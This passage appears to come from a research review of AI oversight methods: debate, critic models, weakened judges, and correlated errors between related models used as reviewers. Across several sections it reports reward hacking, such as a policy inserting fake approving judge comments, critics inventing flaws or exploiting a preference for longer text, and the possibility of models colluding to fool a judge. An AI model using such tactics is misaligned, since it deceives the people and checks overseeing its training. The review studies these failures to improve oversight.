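The debate runs also used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Reward hacking may therefore have come later partly because the policy learned more slowly. Slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak. Still, a run without a critic at the same learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

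#### Whether the judge stayed reliable

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It equals 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ].

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The coefficient fell steadily when the policy trained against the judge alone, and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

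The researchers computed the coefficient on the policy's current answers, which avoids the weakness of a fixed test. But the coefficient combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections into one number. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.52. So does a judge that accepts 74% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. A stable coefficient therefore does not show what share of the remaining errors the judge accepts, or whether those errors have become concentrated where both the critic and the judge miss them.

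The policies did behave differently. Without a critic, the policy learned to add fake comments from the judge or from an approving critic to its answers. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one example from late in training, a problem about a secretary typing letters, the policy made a mistaken assumption about when the last letter arrived. It then added fake comments saying its logic was sound, and the judge accepted the answer.

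With a critic, the policy did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. A person would probably notice the invented comments immediately. The experiment trained a policy and a critic but had no human reviewer, so it cannot show how well a critic protects people from errors they find hard to see.

#### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The judge stayed more reliable with a critique than without one, and more reliable still when the policy could also write a rebuttal. With both, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

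In the debates themselves, however, the critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. For example, it made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. When the policy could reply, it resorted to capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading a rebuttal, and the policy's original solutions improved.

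In one run with the weakened judge, the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The policy soon stopped following its instructions and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was still the easier way to win. The policy improved even though the critic kept inventing errors, which the judge often accepted.

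### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and won on almost all problems. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favor longer text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They also point out that the critic has a built-in advantage, because it can adapt its attack to a solution the policy has already written.

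The collapse fits Rad and colleagues' model, in which training helps only while J, the acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, is positive. If the critic gets every answer rejected, J is zero. No wrong answer passes review, but correct answers get the same reward as wrong ones, so the policy learns nothing from the reward.

Telling the critic to be honest did not solve the problem. The standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the critic's reward depended only on how many votes went against the solution. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end. When a critic objects to everything, its objections are not evidence of a flaw, so the judge has to work out whether each one is valid, which is the kind of checking the critic was supposed to make easier.

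Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones to keep the critic from dominating. They acknowledge that this also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. A word limit could therefore create a new blind spot for flaws that the critic detects but cannot explain briefly enough to convince the judge.

Even within the limit, the critic's output included bold type, capital letters and a claim of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Brown-Cohen and Kenton would tolerate dishonest critiques, because a developer would deploy only the policy's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They are less comfortable with the superficial tactics, but worry that limiting the critic may also suppress substantive objections. An assistant for human reviewers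 would need to be more honest, since people who are shown an invented flaw in every answer may stop believing the real ones.

#### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

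These results are compatible. Suppose a judge without a critic accepts 95% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques lower these rates to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but J is still positive, at 0.15. The judge is also four times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, up from about twice as likely. The policy can therefore keep improving even though the judge's verdicts have become a poor measure of how many solutions are correct.

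Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues largely to the starting point. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems, and the judging also had little room to improve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, there was more room to improve at both solving and criticizing the problems.

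This explanation is plausible but cannot be complete. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real flaws to report and can get more reward by inventing them. But Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over on harder problems until they limited the length of its critiques, and about three quarters of their policy's solutions were correct at its peak. The word limit may matter at least as much as the difficulty of the problems. An experiment that varied the two separately could show which matters more.

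### Overlooked flaws and misjudged flaws

Critics can more easily help reviewers who overlook a flaw than reviewers who see it but underestimate it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* demonstrates this in a simplified version of CodeNames, a party game about word associations. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it picks a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it guesses before the bad one.

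A second program, the overseer, stands in for a human reviewer and sets the reward. The researchers gave it different weaknesses. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, much as someone reviewing a proposed law might miss a detail with serious legal consequences. A biased overseer considers every bad word but halves the clue's similarity to two of them. The researchers compare this to someone who is attached to certain parts of the proposal or gives too little weight to some of its effects.

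Without a critic, the overseer estimates how many good words the clue will produce. With a critic, the policy lists the good words it is aiming for, and the critic raises three objections, each claiming that a particular bad word is closer to the clue than one of the listed words. The overseer checks only these objections and rejects the clue if it considers any valid.

| | True score | Overseer's score | Overseer's accuracy |
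|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, no weakness | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| No critic, negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 43% |
| No critic, biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 41% |
| Critic, negligent or no weakness | 2.95 | 0.78 | 91% |
| Critic, biased | 2.60 | 1.90 | 72% |

The overseer's scores with and without a critic are on different scales. With a critic, the score is the number of good words the policy listed, or zero if the overseer rejects the clue. The score of 0.78 therefore does not mean that the overseer underestimated a policy with a true score of 2.95. A better comparison is a flawless overseer that checks all the bad words itself and scores on the same scale. It gave 0.24 to the policy trained with the negligent overseer and a critic, and 0.22 to the one trained with the biased overseer and a critic. The negligent overseer's score was therefore 0.54 too high, and the biased overseer's was 1.68 too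 high.

With the critic, the negligent overseer performed exactly as well as one without weaknesses, because neither had to search for bad words. This follows directly from how the researchers wrote the programs. The critic could not correct the biased overseer, which may wrongly reject a valid objection. When it does, training rewards a flaw that the critic had pointed out.

The researchers also tested policies with an extra reward for clues that the overseer overrated. With a negligent overseer and no critic, the extra reward lowered the true score from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer's score barely changed. With the same overseer and a critic, the true score fell only from 2.95 to 2.87. With a biased overseer and a critic, it fell from 2.60 to 2.40.

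The negligent overseer still made mistakes on 9% of clues with the critic's help. The overseer judged every objection correctly, so its mistakes all occurred because the critic did not raise a valid objection. The blind spot had moved from the words the overseer ignored to the objections the critic missed. The policy adapted by learning to list either all six good words or none. The researchers think that listing more words made the critic less likely to find a valid objection by chance.

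The game cannot show whether critics learn to exploit people's weaknesses, because an objection in it is a simple comparison that leaves no room for rhetoric. It does suggest which kinds of human error a good critic could correct. Wen and colleagues' reviewers resembled the negligent overseer because they checked programs with only a few simple tests, and a critic could have given them an input that made the program fail. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support for the model's answer. They were closer to the biased overseer, since more evidence may not help someone who misjudges what it means.

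### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critique makes a judge more accurate. They used five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote the answers and critiques, and the weaker one judged the answers. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. The researchers did not train any of the models, so the study shows how good the verdicts were but not what a policy would learn from them.

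Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before.

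Two conditions held in all three of those pairs and failed in the other two. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In all five pairs, a model was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that alone was not enough. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because there were so few pairs. Since the conditions always held or failed together, the study cannot show how much each contributes.

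*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each outcome. In one problem, a program had to build a tree (a branching network of n points) whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted totals that were too small. The critic explained that the total could never be less than 2n − 1, so a tree with three points could not have a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

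In the other example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was zero. The judge wrongly claimed in a table of checks that the program handled this case separately, and accepted the program with high confidence.

The judges that did not benefit also checked less themselves after reading a critique. In sampled transcripts, the judge gpt-oss-20b did its own checking in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Human reviewers may also check less when they have an assistant.

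When critiques helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. This suggests that the judge largely adopted the critic's verdicts, including its mistakes. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, not invented objections. A policy trained on these verdicts would therefore be rewarded for the errors its critic overlooks, and the judge would catch few of them.

Rebuttals barely affected these judges. In the three pairs that benefited, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because training had taught its critic to invent objections. The policy has little to rebut when a critic rarely does this.

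### Frozen, co-trained and opposed assistants

A developer can freeze the assistant, train it alongside the policy to give accurate criticism, or train it to oppose the policy, and each choice rewards different behavior.

| | What training rewards | Where flaws can survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen assistant** | Answers whose flaws this assistant misses or explains badly | In the assistant's unchanging gaps |
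| **Assistant co-trained for accuracy** | Critiques that match the available labels | In flaws missing from the labels, and in warnings that reviewers dismiss |
| **Assistant trained to oppose** | Critiques that get answers rejected | In flaws the assistant cannot find or explain, and in real warnings lost among invented ones |

A frozen assistant gives the policy a fixed target, and there is conflicting evidence on whether this is a serious weakness. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that training the policy and critic together is essential. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026), which used selection instead of training, found no such need. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged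 the results. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this loss of accuracy, and choosing the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain.

Selection works on each problem separately, so it cannot produce a general trick such as adding fake comments from the judge. Training can produce such tricks, and they seem to spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training data, the policy's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough against errors specific to one problem but fail against tricks that work on many problems. This would reconcile the two findings, though DeepMind's was preliminary and Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 problems.

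An assistant trained for accuracy can keep up with the policy if the developer keeps supplying good labels. For example, people could rank critiques of answers from each new version of the policy, as the contractors who trained CriticGPT did for earlier models. But people who miss a flaw may also rank a critique that mentions it too low, which teaches the assistant to leave it out. Rewarding the assistant whenever the team accepts the policy's work would be worse, because the assistant could then earn more reward by not mentioning flaws.

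Even perfect labels may not be enough to remove a reviewer's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the correct answers while keeping the policy's solutions fixed. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. A reviewer can therefore keep accepting a flaw that the assistant has learned to recognize.

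An assistant trained to oppose the policy needs no labels beyond the judge's verdicts, and has the strongest incentive to search for new flaws. It also earns the same reward for a bad argument as for a good one. Arcadia Alignment describes a strong critique of a program that predicted the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. For two points joined to a central starting point, the program's formula gave 6, and the critique claimed that the right number was 4. The judge gave the program practically no chance of being correct. The right number is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first point and, on average, four more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program but relied on a wrong calculation, and a similar critique could just as easily persuade the judge to reject a correct program.

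Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Even without collusion, a critic can fail to recognize the policy's mistakes. That risk may be higher in DeepMind's design, where one network writes both the solutions and the critiques.

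## When the assistant and the trained model share a family or training data

The easiest review assistant to build is another version of the model being trained. OpenAI used a GPT-4 model to criticize ChatGPT's code, and in Google DeepMind's debate experiment a single network wrote both the solutions and the critiques. But models that share a family or training data may make the same mistakes, so the assistant could overlook the flaws that the trained model is most likely to produce.

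### Two kinds of overlap

When the trained model tends to make errors that the assistant cannot see, the assistant misses a larger share of the model's flaws. When people tend to miss the same errors as the assistant, human reviewers also miss a larger share of the flaws that the assistant missed.

In the earlier table of 100 flawed answers, the assistant missed 30 flaws and the human missed 80% of those, leaving a joint blind spot of 24 answers. Suppose an assistant related to the policy misses 45 flaws instead. If the human still misses 80% of what the assistant misses, the joint blind spot grows to 36 answers. If the human catches all 15 additional flaws, it stays at 24. Sharing a family with the policy therefore does harm only when the human misses some of the additional flaws.

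Small differences at the start can persist through training. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, 10% of the policy's answers had a flaw that only the assistant flagged. Suppose the assistant is from the same model family as the policy and cannot detect half of these flaws, while everything else stays the same.

| | Unrelated assistant | Related assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws only the assistant flags, before training | 10% | 5% |
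| Flaws in the joint blind spot, before training | 5% | 10% |
| All flaws, before training | 30% | 30% |
| All flaws, after two rounds | 6.9% | 12.6% |
| Blind-spot share of all flaws, after two rounds | 97% | 99% |
| Answers the team accepts, after two rounds | 95% | 95% |

The policy starts with the same number of flaws in both cases but ends with nearly twice as many when the assistant is a related model. Concentration is nearly the same, because almost all the remaining flaws are in the blind spot either way. The acceptance rate is the same, so a developer who watched only the team's verdicts would have no reason to prefer one assistant to the other.

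### How two models come to share errors

Language models learn from overlapping public text, so a mistake that is common in that text can end up in models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from a set of multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer both failed about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

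Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, creates a closer connection. The new model can pick up the old one's errors along with its knowledge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges related to the model that generated the training data. The two could be the same model, one could descend from the other, or they could belong to the same family. Judges favored models trained on that data, and the bias grew with the closeness of the relationship and with the share of synthetic data. A developer could create this problem unknowingly, for instance by building the assistant on the model that wrote the policy's first training examples.

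An assistant may also favor text that resembles its own. It might then accept a false claim that it could otherwise detect, because the argument is written in a familiar style. Rewording the answer should help with this kind of error, but not with errors caused by gaps in knowledge that both models share.

Models can also influence each other through a shared context. In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays using an AI evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell, even though no model's weights changed. The severity of this divergence did not depend on model size or the amount of shared context in the way the researchers had expected, so the study does not support a simple rule that more shared context means more shared error.

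Finally, the assistant and the policy can come to share errors through old labels. When reviewers accept an answer without noticing a flaw, their records label it as good work. If the developer uses these records to train both the next policy and the next assistant, the policy learns to produce such flaws and the assistant learns to accept them. The same could happen to models from different companies that are trained on the same public preference dataset.

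Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested part of this process by training small policies on labels that a panel of AI judges had approved. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong. When at least 20% were wrong, the policies separated good answers from bad ones by a smaller margin, but any change in how often they ranked the two correctly was too small to measure reliably.

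### Do models overlook their relatives' errors?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine collections and check one another's solutions. They measured the benefit of a checker by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of the answers a checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a model in another family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

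Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were as text, and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models that wrote more like them, even when the models came from different families. A developer who picks an assistant from another company may therefore gain little if the two models reason similarly.

Part of this pattern may come from selection rather than from any preference for familiar work, because many recent models check their own reasoning before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. They suggest that this self-checking leaves little for a second check to find. A model that has already corrected the errors it can detect will mostly leave errors it cannot detect, and a closely related assistant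 may miss those too. An unrelated assistant of equal skill could then catch more errors even if it had the same preference for familiar work.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) made a stricter comparison, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, written by all six, without being told who had written them. After accounting for differences in how lenient each model was and how easy its errors were to accept, the study found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself. However, the answers still carried each model's style, so the result is consistent both with a model missing errors because of gaps in its own knowledge and with it preferring its own style.

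For judges and models that are merely similar, the evidence comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues corrected for this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

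where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to the answer options, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It is zero for independent models and higher for models that make the same mistakes.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the higher marks. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without also making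 it worse.

The trained model's strength can matter more than its family. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models of the time looked for errors in solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own solutions, as one would expect if related models share blind spots. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and was better at catching its own errors. All three were better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

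These studies concern the blind spot that a related assistant would have at the start of training. None of them trained a policy on the verdicts or included a human reviewer.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using an assistant unrelated to the trained model helps only if the two make different mistakes, and unrelated models often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

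These numbers help to fill a gap in the case for judges that answer before they see the policy's work. For such a judge,

false-acceptance rate = P(judge is wrong, given that the policy is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

If the judge solves 70% of the problems the policy gets wrong, the share of the policy's wrong answers it accepts depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The judge would accept 10% if its errors were random, 18% at 60% agreement, and 29% at the 97% agreement that Kim and colleagues found between two closely related Llama models. Chance agreement should be rarer on open-ended problems, which allow many more wrong answers than a four-option question.

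Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models err alike. In the larger set, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. In the smaller set, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. Goel and colleagues, comparing only models from different developers in a group of 130, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions did not explain this. If this trend continues, switching to another company's assistant will help less as models improve.

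Recent measurements by Hossain and colleagues fit this trend. Their judges chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. A correlation of 1 between two judges' errors would mean that both judges always err on the same pairs, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their errors are unrelated.

| Pair of judges | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|
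| Two frontier judges from different companies | 0.42 |
| Two Gemini judges | 0.40 |
| A frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge | 0.07 |

These figures show no difference by company. Among the smaller open-weight judges, the correlation was 0.08 lower within families than across them on RewardBench, and 0.19 higher on another dataset. Hossain and colleagues had predicted a higher correlation within families on both. They do not claim to know why the frontier judges err together.

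It would be a mistake to read the 0.07 as proof that a weak assistant covers a strong model's blind spots. If judge A is wrong on a share a of the pairs and judge B on a share b, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(B is wrong, given that A is wrong) = b + ρ · √[ b(1 − b)(1 − a) / a ].

The frontier judges were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the open-weight judges on about 34%. Based on these averages, a second frontier judge would miss about 48% of the first one's errors, and an open-weight judge would miss about 43%. The open-weight judge would miss almost as many because it makes so many errors itself, even though they are nearly unrelated to the frontier judge's. It would also raise far more false alarms.

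Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the correlation between strong judges. Suppose 4% of the pairs have the wrong label, and two judges each truly err on 4% of pairs, independently. Both will seem to err on nearly every mislabeled pair. Each will appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. If a weaker judge truly errs on a third of the pairs, also independently, its apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.1 with those of either strong judge.

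These invented numbers come close to the measured ones, although nobody has shown that RewardBench contains that many wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors that a few wrong labels hardly affect the result. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges matched the labels only 68% of the time and still had a correlation of 0.41. Wrong labels could explain that result only if they were much more common.

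*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) offers more evidence against a special role for families. Li and Hai collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. Open-weight models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6 on the flawed items. This figure can't be compared with those of Hossain and colleagues, because it describes an assumed underlying score rather than the votes. After adjusting for ability and subject, Li and Hai could not distinguish the effect of sharing a family from zero.

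The flaws in their test were planted or came from existing datasets, so the result shows whether two related reviewers err together on mistakes that neither of them made. Lu and colleagues and *Verification Mirage* examined whether a reviewer overlooks the mistakes of a related policy. Because these are different questions, the findings could both be right.

#### Overlap with the human reviewer

Researchers know much less about whether AI assistants and people miss the same errors. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that they miss some of the same errors, but not all. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research on image recognition, in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If the same is true of language models, better assistants might catch more flaws but still miss the ones that people are especially bad at catching.

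*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives one reason to value human reviewers. On the task of labeling how pairs of sentences relate, its human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, while its panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to 2.2. When all nine AI judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. But the study treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct label, so it did not count mistakes that most people share. The comparison may therefore make human errors look more independent than they are.

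### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to notice shared errors by comparing the assistant's scores with the human's. But as Afrin and Shihab showed for panels of judges, disagreement reflects only the errors that reviewers do not share. Suppose the human's and the assistant's scores each have an error with variance σ², and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has the variance

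σ² · (1 + ρ) / 2.

Disagreement, defined as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, has the expected value

σ² · (1 − ρ) / 2,

provided neither reviewer is consistently stricter than the other. The two expressions add up to σ². For reviewers of a given quality, less disagreement means that more of their error survives averaging.

With σ² = 1 and independent errors, the average score has an error variance of 0.5 and the expected disagreement is 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average rises to 0.9 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.1. The second pair's average score is less accurate, even though the reviewers' closer agreement makes the pair look more reliable.

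The difference between the independent and correlated pairs matters more when the policy searches for high scores. With v as the error variance of the average, the earlier limit of √(2v · log K) on the expected overestimate is 2.1 for the best of 100 candidates with the independent pair and 2.9 with the correlated pair. The independent pair's limit reaches 2.9 only at about 4,000 candidates, so replacing the independent assistant with the correlated one raises the limit as much as letting the policy search 40 times as many answers. The chosen candidate's quality falls short of the truly best candidate's by at most twice the limit.

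Afrin and Shihab extend these limits to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions given all the results so far. A policy that has found its reviewers' weaknesses would break that condition. Review teams also seldom average two scores, because a person normally reads the assistant's comments before deciding.

Scores alone cannot reveal an error that the human and the assistant share. If both overrate an essay because they missed the same false claim, someone has to check the claim by other means to find the error.

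That check can mislead. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the standard of quality looks exactly like an error that all reviewers share, and leaves their disagreement unchanged. Wrong labels in an answer key are one example of this problem. They propose using two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a judge kept out of training. Neither standard's noise then contributes to the covariances between errors measured against the first and errors measured against the second.

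### A related judge that was hardest to fool

The most direct test of how a shared model family affects training gave the opposite of the expected result. In Wang's experiments with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the trained models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the judges came from Qwen, Meta's Llama and OLMo, a family of open models. The judges saw no answer key and answered only "yes" or "no".

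To measure how far each judge was fooled, Wang divided the rise in its false-acceptance rate by the largest rise possible. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, the rate has risen by 31 of a possible 84 points, which gives 0.37. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Starting skill is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer from the untrained policy above a random wrong one, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5.

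| Judge | Starting skill | How far fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Among the three largest judges, the one from the policy's own model family was fooled least, by a wide margin. But it was also the most skilled at the start, so its family may have had nothing to do with the result. Across all of Wang's combinations of policy and judge, more skilled judges tended to be fooled less.

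Comparing judges of similar starting skill gives a different impression. The Llama judge with 8 billion parameters started at the same skill level as the Qwen judge with 3 billion, but ended up being fooled less. The smaller Llama judge also did better than the smallest Qwen judge. The OLMo judges, which are as unrelated to the policy as the Llama judges, did no better than the Qwen judges closest to them in skill. Because there are so few judges, and their size varies along with their family, these comparisons can't settle whether sharing a family with the policy helps or harms a judge.

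Wang measured starting skill on the policy's own answers, so if a related judge were blind to the policy's typical errors, its score would already be lower. Matching judges on that score can show whether training exploits a related judge more easily, but even a perfect match would hide any larger blind spot the related judge had before training.

A related judge may also have an advantage, because it may have seen the same kinds of mistakes in training or be used to how the policy sets out a solution. When each judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, the largest Qwen judge at first accepted 16% of the small policy's wrong answers, compared with 28% for the largest Llama judge and 27% for the largest OLMo judge. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could general skill at mathematics. A developer can also train a related assistant to spot the policy's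 mistakes, as OpenAI did when it trained CriticGPT on bugs in ChatGPT's code. DeepMind's critic improved its policy's accuracy even though the two shared all their weights.

Training can make an unrelated judge less independent over time. When Wang's policies were trained against the smaller Llama judge, they stopped marking the final number the way they had learned to and instead wrote "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own solutions. That change is harmless in itself. But if judges are more lenient toward text that resembles their own, as Lu and colleagues found, a policy can earn reward by writing more like its judge, and the benefit of choosing an unrelated judge would then fade.

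In each of 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the larger model on the smaller one's labels for 15 language tasks. The larger model learned more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. This relationship was weaker but still present after they allowed for differences in accuracy. A model seems to learn more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own, although the models in this study learned from labels on questions, not from reviews of their own answers.

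In both experiments, an AI supervised the training of a policy or student, with no human involved. Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on a single task, with two to four runs for each combination.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

Wang's comparison could not separate kinship from skill partly because every policy came from the same family. A better design would use policies and assistants from two families, A and B, and test every combination. Suppose the assistants missed the following shares of flawed answers (the numbers are invented):

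| | Flaws of policy A | Flaws of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 40% | 25% |
| **Assistant B** | 35% | 30% |

Policy A's flaws are harder for both assistants, so comparing the two figures for assistant A would exaggerate the effect of kinship. Instead, subtract the difference between policies for assistant B from the difference for assistant A:

(40 − 25) − (35 − 30) = 10 points.

This sum counts the effect of a shared family twice, once for each family, so sharing a family adds 5 points to the miss rate on average. The assistants' general skill and the general difficulty of each policy's flaws cancel out, provided their effects are additive. *Verification Mirage* used a more elaborate version of this method for models judging their own errors.

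The assistants would also need the same instructions, time to reason and rate of false alarms, since an assistant can miss fewer flaws by objecting to everything. A related assistant might miss the trained model's flaws because it has the same gaps in knowledge or because it prefers the same style. To tell these apart, the researchers could have a third model reword every answer without changing its content. If related assistants then missed no more flaws than unrelated ones, style would be the likely cause. To test the influence of training data, the researchers could build two assistants from one base model, training one on text from the trained model and the other on equally good text from elsewhere.

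Human reviewers would then judge the same answers, first without help and later with comments from one of the assistants. The unaided judgments would show which of the flaws missed by the assistant reviewers catch on their own, and the assisted judgments would show how many of those they still catch when the assistant's comments don't mention them. Without this step, a kinship effect of 5 points could mean that the assistant and the reviewers both miss more of the same flaws, or that the number they both miss is unchanged.

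Finally, the researchers would train both policies against both assisted teams, with equal optimization pressure and an answer key that is not used in the reward. If the related pairs started with a larger blind spot, more of their flaws would be expected to survive, as in the retraining example. If the gap between related and unrelated pairs widened more than this predicts, training would be exploiting the relationship between policy and assistant. If the gap narrowed, the policies might be becoming more like whichever assistant reviews them.

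## How to detect the concentration of errors and reduce it

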